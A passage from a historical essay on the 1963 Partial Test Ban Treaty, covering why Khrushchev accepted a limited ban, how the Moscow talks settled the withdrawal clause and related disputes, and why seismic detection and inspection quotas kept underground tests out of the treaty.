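The quarrel with China might also explain why Khrushchev waited. An agreement with Washington was bound to offend Beijing, so he had reason to hold back while he still hoped to repair relations. Once the split was in the open, he had less to lose. This is a reasonable inference, but much of the evidence for it comes from Americans who were preoccupied with China. At the White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, suggested that with Soviet cooperation the Chinese could be dealt with, even if it took an "accidental" bomb on their nuclear facilities. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Harriman may therefore have been too ready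 to see his own government's concerns in Soviet policy.

Testing schedules had changed too. The two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and both were in the middle of an atmospheric series when Kuznetsov rejected the limited draft. Accepting it then would have cut those tests short. In July 1963 neither had a series under way, apart from the small explosions that Kennedy suspected, so a ban interrupted less testing. Their weapons scientists had not finished, however, since the Americans already had a list of tests for 1964.

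The United States may also have privately assured the Soviet Union that it would limit underground tests. Khrushchev had previously wanted a moratorium on these tests as part of any limited ban. Before the June meeting, Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, an ambassador who advised Kennedy on Soviet affairs, had discussed a partial ban with Dobrynin. They told him that the Soviet Union could use it to catch up with the American lead in tactical nuclear weapons. The State Department memorandum describes one record in which Thompson also told the Soviet side that the United States would hold back on underground testing unless the Soviet Union did too much of it. In another record, this appears only as a point the Americans could make. If Thompson did say it, Khrushchev could have dropped his demand for a moratorium because he expected some restraint anyway.

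Money probably mattered too. Harriman reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev opened the talks by mentioning the burden of military spending, and the CIA thought he hoped better relations in Europe would let him cut his defence budget. But it is hard to see why money would have mattered more to him in July than in January.

### What the crisis contributed

Wenger and Suri criticise older histories for treating the improvement in US-Soviet relations as a more or less direct result of the nuclear stalemate. They argue that disputes within each alliance and pressure for reform at home also pushed the leaders towards the détente of 1963, though they accept that neither superpower was seriously willing to risk nuclear war after October 1962. The missile crisis therefore seems to have been one of several causes, but this does not show how large a part it played.

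In *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, Mastny (2008) asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente. Besides the test ban and a non-aggression pact, Khrushchev proposed a freeze on military budgets and an agreement on the number of troops in the two German states. The State Department wanted to avoid the pact because it would divide NATO, and Harriman had instructions to keep it separate from the test ban. But Khrushchev did not insist, so it is uncertain how much he would have conceded for a broader settlement. Any fear left over from the crisis did not persuade either side to take a serious risk over Germany, the subject of their previous confrontation.

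The crisis probably had its greatest effect in the winter of 1962–63. It brought the test ban back to the top of the leaders' correspondence, and it is the most likely reason Khrushchev offered inspections in December, an offer he explained by referring to Cuba. It may also have kept Kennedy and Macmillan writing to him in the spring, when Kennedy's secretary of state saw little point in it. It influenced the July decision less directly. The leaders had spent the months after the crisis trying for a comprehensive ban, and when that failed, the limited ban was the main version left. The break with China and the pause in testing then gave Khrushchev reasons to accept it that he had not had in August 1962.

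A limited ban might well have come without the missile crisis, since the draft already existed and most of the other pressures for a ban did not depend on Cuba. It would probably have come later, though, and the delay could have prevented it altogether, because Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963 and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power eleven months later.

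## How were the Moscow talks finished in eleven days?

Averell Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, arrived in Moscow on 14 July, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). Khrushchev had already offered a ban in the three environments, but they still had to settle several disputes over the text and keep the treaty separate from the non-aggression pact he wanted. The American delegation sent telegrams to Washington every day, so the talks can be followed closely, though only from the American side.

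### A month of preparation

By 13 June the Kennedy administration had chosen Harriman for the talks. He had first negotiated with Stalin in the Kremlin in 1941. It had also considered John McCloy, Kennedy's former disarmament adviser. A new group of senior officials under the Committee of Principals began preparing for the talks, and spent most of its meeting that day on an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Harriman played down the test ban as "merely a star on the stage of events", according to the State Department memorandum on the preparations.

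The Americans therefore did much of their work on the limited ban in the eight days after Khrushchev's East Berlin speech of 2 July. Kennedy discussed the mission with his advisers on 3 July, in a conversation recorded in the Miller Center's *Meetings* (1963). The Committee of Principals met on 8 July and the National Security Council on 9 July. The JFK Library's *National Security Council meetings, 1963* (1963) includes a draft treaty among the papers for the 9 July meeting.

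Kennedy gave Harriman his instructions on 10 July. According to the Office of the Historian, Kennedy told him to seek the most comprehensive test ban he could get. Kennedy did not expect the Soviet Union to agree to a comprehensive ban, and told Harriman to fall back on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Harriman was also to find out what Soviet leaders thought about other measures, such as nuclear-free zones and a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

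The April letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in a State Department telegram, promised envoys "empowered to speak for us". Harriman had authority to negotiate a treaty in Moscow without taking it back to the conference in Geneva. But he referred every new version of the disputed withdrawal clause to Washington and telephoned the White House for approval before initialling the treaty.

Harriman stopped in London on his way to Moscow. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Harriman (1963) reported that Macmillan had agreed to instruct Hailsham, the minister of science, to support the American position wherever the two delegations disagreed. Hailsham had questions about the 1962 draft, but Harriman insisted on presenting it. Hailsham acknowledged that his instructions were to accept whatever limited ban the Americans and the Soviet Union agreed on, which in effect left only two governments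 to satisfy. The Americans and British also decided to discuss the test ban first, then the spread of nuclear weapons, and the non-aggression pact last.

Harriman brought nine people with him from Washington.

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Averell Harriman | Under secretary of state for political affairs |
| Adrian Fisher | Deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
| Carl Kaysen | Deputy special assistant to the president |
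| William Tyler | Assistant secretary of state |
| John McNaughton | Senior civilian official in the Defense Department |
| Franklin Long | Scientist at the arms control agency |
| Frank Press | Seismologist and consultant to the arms control agency |
| Alexander Akalovsky | Political affairs officer at the arms control agency |
| Neville Nordness | Public affairs adviser at the arms control agency |
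| Frank Cash | State Department officer in charge of German political affairs |

Foy Kohler, the American ambassador, joined them in Moscow. Five of the ten worked for or advised the arms control agency. The Joint Chiefs had sent a general to the June planning meeting but had no officer in the party.

### Khrushchev rules out inspections

Khrushchev received the two envoys in his Kremlin office on 15 July and talked with them for more than three hours. He named a test ban, the non-aggression pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty as subjects for agreement, and joked that they might settle them all before dinner.

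Khrushchev then said he would not accept a single inspection, even the two or three a year he had offered in December. That ended any chance of a comprehensive ban. Harriman and Hailsham put on record that their governments would have preferred one, but Harriman told Washington that there was "obviously no use arguing point", according to a State Department note on the talks. Both sides said they were ready to sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

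Two American and two British scientists had come to Moscow, and Harriman suggested that they meet Soviet scientists to discuss how to identify underground explosions. Khrushchev saw no need, arguing that both sides would repeat what they had said before and only prolong the talks. The negotiators put the question aside in one afternoon, after years of discussing it in Geneva.

Khrushchev handed over Soviet drafts of the test ban and the non-aggression pact, and asked whether his guests wanted to read them before signing. Harriman gave him the Western draft of August 1962, which was longer. Gromyko immediately noticed that it allowed explosions for peaceful purposes. Valerian Zorin, another Soviet official, pointed out that it did not mention France.

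The Soviet draft mentioned France, and Hailsham objected that three governments could not commit an absent fourth. According to Harriman, Khrushchev agreed to drop the reference but reserved the right to reconsider if France went on testing. Khrushchev told the envoys to work out the text with Gromyko and come back to him only if they got stuck. He thought they already agreed on the substance.

### Peaceful explosions in exchange for a withdrawal clause

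Gromyko took over the next day, with ten advisers. He accepted much of the Western draft, including the rule on radioactive debris from underground tests, the ban on helping other states to test, and the requirement that each party ratify the treaty. He objected to two clauses.

One article of the Western draft allowed peaceful nuclear explosions if all the original parties consented. Gromyko objected that the treaty already exempted underground explosions and that another exception would make it look weaker to the public. Hailsham pointed out that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests and so also permitted peaceful explosions. Gromyko did not defend the Soviet wording and suggested making it more specific.

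The other clause let a party withdraw. Gromyko did not deny that a state might have to leave, but he saw no reason to advertise the possibility. Hailsham agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when getting married. But as a lawyer, he thought it safer to write the conditions down, because without a clause a party might leave with no warning. Harriman was mainly concerned about China, because if it tested a bomb, the United States might want to resume testing in the atmosphere. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, he also reported telling Gromyko that the Soviet government had made a similar reservation about France.

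Harriman had planned to trade one clause for the other, and Washington approved this on 16 July. A day later, the State Department suggested that he try to keep the part of the peaceful explosions clause that required unanimous consent. Harriman told the department in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had already tried this and failed.

On 17 July, Gromyko asked whether the Americans would give up the clause on peaceful explosions. Harriman said he believed they could if the treaty had a withdrawal clause. When Gromyko asked whether the Senate would object to a treaty without one, Harriman replied that this was an understatement and that approval "might be impossible", according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. Gromyko promised to study the proposal, in a tone that convinced the Americans he would accept.

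The trade led to changes in two other articles. The Western draft had required two-thirds of the parties, including all the original ones, to approve any amendment. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher proposed a simple majority instead, to make it easier to amend the treaty later to allow the Plowshare explosions. The final treaty requires a simple majority, and the three original parties kept their veto.

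The Americans also wanted Article I to make clear that the ban now covered peaceful explosions. A drafting committee, with Fisher, McNaughton and Akalovsky representing the United States, met on the morning of 17 July and agreed on wording that prohibited weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that, near the end of the talks, Kennedy and his advisers worried that opponents might take this phrase to mean that the treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons in war. They kept the wording, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Harriman to mention informally to Gromyko that the treaty had nothing to do with self-defence, and to report the result by telephone, according to the State Department.

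### The wording about "extraordinary events"

The Office of the Historian dates the settlement of the withdrawal question to 17 July. The two sides had the outline of a trade by then, but they argued for another five days about when a party could leave the treaty.

Harriman's first proposal in Moscow let a party reconsider its position if another party broke the treaty or any other state carried out a test of the kind the treaty banned. The party would have to consult the others and give at least sixty days' notice. Harriman offered to call this a "duration clause", since the word "withdrawal" seemed to bother the Soviet side.

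Gromyko presented his own version on 18 July. It did not mention violations and let a party withdraw because of "extraordinary circumstances", without defining them. He described withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. Harriman found the proposal interesting at first sight but said he had to consult Washington.

Kennedy reviewed three versions of the clause with his advisers the same day. Before he came in, someone said the delegation in Moscow had "pact fever" and needed slowing down, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. George Ball, the under secretary of state, said senators would consider the treaty worthless if a party could leave for reasons unrelated to testing. He also said the Soviet government had given roughly the same justification when it resumed testing in 1961. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security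 adviser, said everyone present agreed that the Soviet Union wanted a treaty and would accept the American wording if the Americans waited.

Harriman had his answer in time for the session at three the next afternoon. The United States insisted that a party could withdraw only after a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments, and only within a limited time. Gromyko complained that this still pointed a finger at possible violators. Harriman reacted sharply and hinted that the talks might break down over the issue. Gromyko denied that he was asking for anything one-sided and said both governments should shift their positions. Hailsham asked whether the Soviet side would reject any reference to a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation. Gromyko answered "Yes, indeed!", according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*.

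Washington told Harriman to "sit tight". In its reply, which Rusk approved, the State Department objected that the Soviet version of the treaty let a party cancel at ninety days' notice for any reason. It also suggested easing tensions by informally discussing the legal difference between a state's power to break a treaty and its right to withdraw under the treaty's terms.

On Saturday 20 July Harriman replaced "prohibited environments" in his text with a reference to the three environments. Gromyko called this change very minor. But Gromyko had brought a new version of his own, in which the circumstances had to be "related to the contents of the treaty", according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Hailsham thought this version was a substantial improvement, and Harriman again asked Washington.

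Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone were among those who met at the State Department on Sunday to discuss the treaty's chances in Congress. McCone said he could accept a withdrawal clause tied to the content of the treaty, according to his record of the meeting, which the State Department published. On Monday the delegations in Moscow settled the remaining difference by adjusting the English translation. They changed "circumstances" to "events" and "contents" to "subject matter" but left the Russian text as it was, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

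The final withdrawal clause, which East Germany printed in English in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1964), is closer to Gromyko's version than to Harriman's. It describes withdrawal as a right that a state has "in exercising its national sovereignty" and mentions neither violations nor nuclear explosions. It does include the link to the treaty's subject that the Americans needed for the Senate. Bundy had been right that the Soviet side would give way if the Americans waited, but the Soviets conceded only part of what the Americans had asked for.

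Gromyko also presented a complete Soviet text of the treaty on 19 July, which reopened an article that Harriman thought the drafting committee had settled. The Soviet text included a new passage on how a future comprehensive treaty would treat underground explosions that released debris. Hailsham called the passage unintelligible, and Harriman suspected that its purpose was propaganda. The drafting committee replaced it with a statement that the rule on such explosions was "without prejudice" to a future ban on all tests.

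### The non-aggression pact

The pact gave the Americans more reason to fear a delay. Gromyko brought up the pact on 17 July and implied that progress on it would determine how optimistic the two sides' public statements could be.

Harriman did not reject the idea outright, but said the pact should include control posts to guard against surprise attack, which Khrushchev had suggested on 15 July, and a promise not to interfere with Western access to West Berlin. Gromyko said he was greatly disappointed. He argued that Berlin belonged to the question of a German peace treaty and that bringing it in would only complicate matters. Harriman warned Washington that night that the Soviet side might hold up the test ban to get the pact.

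The next day Gromyko asked to have the test ban and the pact signed at the same time. Harriman replied that he had no authority to negotiate for thirteen other NATO members. He said the leaders' letters had arranged talks about a test ban, and he had first heard of a link with the pact in Khrushchev's speech of 2 July. He could mention the discussion in the final communiqué and promise to consult the allies, but nothing more, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*.

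Gromyko was still calling the non-aggression pact the main difficulty on 19 July. The Office of the Historian reports that he eventually agreed not to make the test ban depend on it. By 23 July he and the Western envoys were discussing only how the communiqué should describe it. Harriman reported in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* that Hailsham had drafted a passage Washington thought was about right, and he argued that vague language gave the allies less to object to.

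Harriman also gave up a goal of Kennedy's, an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, in which Khrushchev and Gromyko showed no interest. In another message home, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman said he would play the subject down unless he heard otherwise, as he expected that pursuing it would lead them to bring up the multilateral force and American nuclear weapons in Europe. Both sides therefore saved time by putting off the subjects that involved Germany and NATO.

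### France and the unrecognised governments

France was still testing nuclear weapons. Macmillan had accepted in London that France would probably join the test ban only in return for some special arrangement, and he volunteered to handle the matter. In Moscow, Hailsham promised to try to persuade the French but would not guarantee success.

The envoys raised the subject of France again in a private talk with Gromyko on 22 July. Harriman wondered whether to add a sentence to the withdrawal article expressing the hope that other countries would join, according to his *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*. In Washington on the same day, Ball sent Kennedy a twelve-page memorandum on offering nuclear assistance to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, according to the State Department's list of documents from that month. A day later Kennedy advised the British not to mention the allies in the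 first message to de Gaulle because doing so would be "a red rag to the General", according to notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* of 23 July. The three governments finished the treaty without waiting for France, which never signed it.

The negotiators also had to decide how governments that some of them did not recognise could join. The United States recognised neither East Germany nor the Communist government in Beijing, and it did not want accepting their signatures to look like recognition. Gromyko had offered to make the Soviet Union the treaty's sole depositary, the government that receives signatures and ratifications. When the Americans suggested the United Nations, a neutral country or all three original parties, he said he had made the offer only out of politeness. Three depositaries helped because a government could join through a capital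 that recognised it, but this did not settle whether the other two had to treat that government as a party.

This was the last obstacle, and it held up the final meeting on 25 July. Harriman had sent Gromyko a letter about it that morning. Gromyko postponed the session twice, finally to half past four, and then handed over a reply that Harriman thought made things worse. Gromyko and the two envoys then met alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that he had explained he was worried about votes in the Senate, where there was a China lobby. He proposed that Gromyko take back his letter. They dropped the exchange of letters and agreed on an oral understanding instead.

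Harriman then asked for time to telephone Washington, as the State Department's *Telegram 347 from Moscow, July 26* reports. Kaysen read the substance of the understanding to Bundy twice. Kennedy was on another call, and Bundy apparently asked him to interrupt it. According to *Harriman's Personal Notes on Meeting with Gromyko, July 25*, Bundy came back and said, "Okay—when will you initial it?" The Americans returned to the meeting room, and Harriman asked Gromyko for the copies. The three delegations initialled the treaty that day.

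### Did a small delegation make the talks faster?

The small number of people involved partly explains the speed of the talks. Only a handful of people sat on the drafting committee, and Harriman, Hailsham and Gromyko dealt with several of the most awkward subjects alone. But Gromyko brought ten advisers to the session on 16 July, so his delegation was not especially small. The test ban talks of January 1963 had been confined to diplomats from the same three countries, and they had failed.

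Hailsham was less exacting about the text than Harriman. On 19 July he admitted he was not sure he understood the Soviet position, and the next day he said he could sign either side's version of two articles. Still, his question to Gromyko clarified the dispute over withdrawal, and Washington liked his wording on the pact. His approach probably made little difference to the pace of the talks, because his instructions were to accept whatever the other two agreed.

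Washington's quick answers are easier to connect to the speed of the talks. The delegation received comments on Gromyko's withdrawal clause in less than a day, and permission to initial the treaty in a single phone call. The time difference helped, because Moscow was seven hours ahead. When a session ended at six in the evening, it was late morning in Washington, and officials had the rest of the day to prepare a reply.

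American officials could answer quickly partly because so few of them had a say. Telegrams about the talks carried the codeword "Ban", which restricted who could see them. Seven people, including Kennedy, attended the meeting on the withdrawal clause on 18 July, and none of them represented the armed forces. A suggestion to convene the Committee of Principals with the Joint Chiefs was turned down. A year earlier, any agency on that committee could hold up a negotiating position. Kennedy asked for a list of the treaty's military disadvantages so that he could answer critics, but he did not let the Chiefs negotiate its terms. Keeping them out of the negotiations saved time in July, although he would still need their support when the treaty reached the Senate.

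## Why did the treaty leave out underground tests?

The inspections that Khrushchev ruled out in Moscow were meant to help distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The three governments had been arguing about this problem since 1958.

### Detecting nuclear tests

An explosion in the open air sends out sound and radio waves that distant instruments can record, and the wind carries its radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft can collect samples. Sound from an explosion in the ocean travels well through water. Tests in space were harder to detect. When a bomb explodes deep enough underground, the rock traps the debris, and other countries can detect only seismic waves like those from an earthquake.

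Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that experts at the time relied almost entirely on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which passes through the Earth much as sound passes through air. They could estimate where a P-wave had started by comparing when it reached several stations, but it was harder to tell what had caused it. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. But a small P-wave often rises gradually out of the background vibration, which makes it impossible to tell which way the ground moved first.

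Small earthquakes are also very common. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear test that fully contained its debris. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves similar in strength to Rainier's.

### The Conference of Experts

Rainier was still the only test of its kind when the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met to work out how to monitor a test ban. They had little trouble working out how to monitor tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. For underground tests, the number of monitoring stations they needed depended on how small an explosion they wanted to identify.

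The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers. The conference recommended a network of about this size, which it expected to identify 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts thought they could locate such events to within about five miles but could identify one-kiloton explosions only in unusually favourable conditions.

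Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look the same as deep five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of these events to tell whether they were earthquakes or explosions. The experts did not settle who would staff the monitoring posts or whether a government could veto an inspection on its own territory.

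### Hardtack II

In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States set off eight underground explosions in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II series. Only two, Blanca (19 kilotons) and Logan (5 kilotons), produced seismic records good enough to check the experts' conclusions. On 5 January 1959 the American delegate, James Wadsworth, told Semyon Tsarapkin that the proposed network would identify 90 percent of explosions only at yields of about 20 kilotons or more. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the government's scientific advisers considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. Burr and Montford report that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles nevertheless expected the Soviets to see the reversal as "a breach of faith".

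Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then gave Congress an even more discouraging estimate. He thought 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear the true number in those two countries was about zero.

The error arose partly because Romney assumed there were about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated how strongly an explosion would shake the ground. Richards and Zavales think he used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. This gives a five-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 4.4. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, or almost 5.0 for the same explosion. Weak earthquakes are much more common than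 strong ones, so this underestimate added many events that inspectors would have had to treat as possible tests.

The Soviet delegation was right to dispute the American conclusions. It first argued only that the Americans had not used the seismometers specified in 1958. Later it made the better argument that the American averages included stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens seismic waves, so the explosions seemed smaller than they were. But the Americans were right that the first movement of the ground was harder to read than the experts had assumed. Burr and Montford add that the Air Force's figures for small Soviet earthquakes were so highly classified that it took several years for anyone to discover the mistake.

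Detection looked even harder after early 1959, when Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research organisation RAND, suggested that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The surrounding rock would shake much less, which in theory could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Other American advisers doubted that this was practical, because hiding a ten-kiloton test would require a cavity of about a million cubic metres. In July Eisenhower heard a briefing that combined Latter's theory with the inflated earthquake figures, and concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". When Latter and Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, presented the theory in Geneva later that year, Bethe thought the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned". They accepted the physics but said there was no proof that the method would work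 in practice.

### What Project VELA found

Hardtack II also brought seismologists far more money. In 1959 the Defense Department began Project VELA, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the American government later built a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations.

The early results were mixed. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Its signals were stronger than those of the five-kiloton Logan test, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden picked them up. But seismologists misjudged its location so badly that the test site would have fallen outside the area open to inspection under rules the Soviet Union had proposed. They also put its depth at about 130 kilometres instead of about 350 metres, so under those rules it would have counted as an earthquake. In March 1962 the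 American and British governments still saw no significant improvement in what national systems could detect, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*.

That summer VELA's researchers corrected the estimated number of shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union from about 100 a year to about 40. The earlier estimates were based on records from 1932 and 1936. American officials now expected only 10 to 15 events of that size a year to remain unidentified, so they could ask for fewer inspections.

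### From twenty inspections to three

In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested to Eisenhower that the powers agree on a fixed number of inspections a year, so that the control commission would not have to vote on each one. He gave no figure but said the number need not be large. The Americans expected about 100 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union and wanted to inspect about one in five, so they proposed 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three in 1960.

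In 1961 the Western governments said they could accept fewer than 20 inspections if there were fewer unidentified events. According to Dean (1963), *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, they would accept 12 if the Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 events. They wanted one more inspection for every five events above 60, up to 20 inspections. The Soviet Union withdrew its own offer in November 1961 and proposed no number for the next year.

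The dispute is over what Dean told Vasily Kuznetsov at two meetings in New York in the autumn of 1962. According to William Foster's statement to the Geneva conference, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva*, Dean mentioned "a small number" of inspections on 30 October without giving a figure. On 7 November Dean said the United States might accept eight to ten. A Soviet diplomat later checked this figure with Alexander Akalovsky, who had accompanied Dean.

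Dean remembered the conversations a little differently. He wrote that Kuznetsov asked in late October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, and that he replied "emphatically no". By his account, Kuznetsov then read out a memorandum from Khrushchev on 7 November allowing at most two or three inspections by invitation. According to Foster, the Soviet position that day still excluded all inspections. Both men may have been describing the same position, since the Soviet government could have refused to issue any invitations. Both American accounts say that Dean gave the figure of eight to ten inspections on 7 November, six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy.

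Khrushchev may still have believed that two or three inspections would be enough. Soviet delegates said that in October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told the Soviet scientist Yevgeni Fedorov that such a quota would open the way to an agreement. Jacobson and Stein point out that Western delegates never denied this. Wiesner may have meant only that the offer would restart the bargaining, and the Soviets may have thought it would be enough to get a treaty.

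On 28 December, the date of Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev, Anatoly Dobrynin told Averell Harriman that the principle of inspection had been accepted and the difference was "only how many", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*. In the January 1963 talks, Foster had permission to settle for five inspections, but he could not do so because the Soviet delegates would discuss only two or three. In February he formally offered seven.

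The two governments disagreed about more than the number of inspections. The Western proposal of 1 April would have limited each search to 500 square kilometres. It would have let the host country fly the inspectors there in its own aircraft, choose the route and send an equal number of its own people. The Soviet delegates refused to discuss these arrangements until the West accepted their figure. Many American officials therefore doubted that agreeing on the number would have produced a treaty.

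### What an inspection quota could achieve

Suppose seismometers record 100 events a year in the Soviet Union that nobody can identify, and one of them is a hidden nuclear test. If inspectors choose 20 of these events at random, they have a 20 percent chance of visiting the site of the test. If five of the 100 events are hidden tests, the chance of missing all five is about 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent, so the chance of visiting at least one is about 67 percent.

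| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of one hidden test | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |

The calculation assumes that all the events look equally suspicious, that the inspectors use their whole quota and that each event has the same independent chance of a visit. If the inspectors instead drew exactly 20 events from a fixed list of 100, the result would be 68 percent rather than 67. Visiting a site is also easier than finding proof of a test there. In 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought an inspection had a very small chance of success. But spies or photographs could help inspectors choose better than at random.

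American officials did not expect to catch every violation. They wanted the risk of being caught to be high enough to deter a government from cheating, especially if it needed several tests to develop a weapon. Three inspections would do little to deter cheating if there were 100 suspicious events. Dean also argued that three inspections would amount to one in practice, because the United States would always want to keep at least one in reserve, and using the first would start a long argument about the other two.

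But VELA had weakened the case for a large quota. If only 15 events a year remained unidentified, three inspections would cover one in five, the same share as 20 inspections for 100 events. On that estimate, Khrushchev's offer was about right by the Americans' own rule for events of magnitude 4.75 or more. By 1962 the Americans were also proposing to ban smaller underground tests, which gave them a reason to want more inspections because smaller earthquakes are more common. Still, Wiesner thought five inspections would be enough, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six.

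A treaty also needed the Senate's approval. Hubert Humphrey, a Democratic senator who supported a test ban, told other delegations in Geneva that the Senate would not approve a treaty with only three inspections. Republicans in Congress wanted to return to the old terms, apparently 20 inspections and 19 internationally staffed control posts on Soviet territory. Kennedy therefore could not compromise as far as his scientific advisers thought was safe.

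### Spies and observers

Khrushchev had military reasons to keep inspectors out. In his memoirs he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also had a recent reason to fear spies. A few months before he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, Soviet security officers had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had given the Americans and British important information about Soviet forces.

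The Americans gave him some grounds for suspicion. Burr and Montford find that U.S. officials saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society, and in January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the importance of getting "qualified observers within the USSR". A 1960 study sponsored by the Defense Department assumed that the United States would build large airfields in the Soviet Union to supply the control posts. The U.S. government soon dismissed the study's cost estimate of one to five billion dollars as inflated, but the Soviet military would hardly have welcomed the airfields, whatever they cost.

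Kennedy tried to reassure Khrushchev in his December letter. He promised to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to an inspection site and said he would keep a test ban separate from efforts to gather other information. Khrushchev replied on 7 January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and was offering it only to reach an agreement.

### The limited ban as a way out

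The Partial Test Ban Treaty removed this dispute by banning only tests that states could detect with their national technical means, so the negotiators in Moscow did not have to agree on control posts, an inspection quota or rules of entry. Like the American and Soviet pledges of 1991, the treaty gave no government a right to inspect another, but states could detect most violations from outside.

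National detection systems could not pick up every underground test. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, judged that these systems were adequate for the atmosphere and the oceans but would have difficulty detecting tests in lakes or outer space. The Americans accepted the risk of missing tests in those places, probably because a government that could legally test underground had less reason to cheat elsewhere. McNamara had told Kennedy in the summer of 1962 that a ban on atmospheric tests would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Because underground tests remained legal, the treaty was also easier for both militaries to accept.

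### Could better seismology have saved a comprehensive ban?

In August 1962 Kuznetsov met Dean and Wiesner in Dean's hotel room in Geneva. According to the Office of the Historian's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, he told them that the Soviet government considered on-site inspection an entirely political problem. He seemed to acknowledge that some events would go unidentified every year, but asked the Americans to accept the risk. Wiesner offered to send scientists to Moscow to explain how random inspections would work, and Kuznetsov refused because their findings could not affect a political decision.

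Better seismology was therefore unlikely to persuade Khrushchev to admit more inspectors, but it might have led the Americans to stop insisting on inspections. The Soviet government was already offering a comprehensive ban that each country would monitor only with its own instruments. Kuznetsov suggested that better long-distance detection might, in a few years, make the United States more willing to consider a test ban without inspections.

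Seismologists were close to finding a reliable way to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than underground explosions with P-waves of the same size. In June 1963, the month before the Moscow talks, American seismologists published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Among events with regional waves of the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times stronger than the strongest from any explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. Later research found that, at magnitude 4.5 and above, seismologists could rule out an explosion in 90 percent of events because the source was too deep or too far out at sea, and could identify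 the rest by comparing their surface waves with their P-waves.

If Kennedy had known this in 1963, he could have made a much stronger case for a comprehensive ban without inspectors, but he would probably still have struggled to get it through the Senate. Opponents could have pointed to very small tests and to Latter's cavities, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing in every environment even if the Soviet Union did not cheat. How much risk to accept was a political question in Washington as well as in Moscow. Even after the science improved, governments did not begin the negotiations that finally produced a comprehensive ban until 1994.

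## How did the Moscow–Washington hotline come about?

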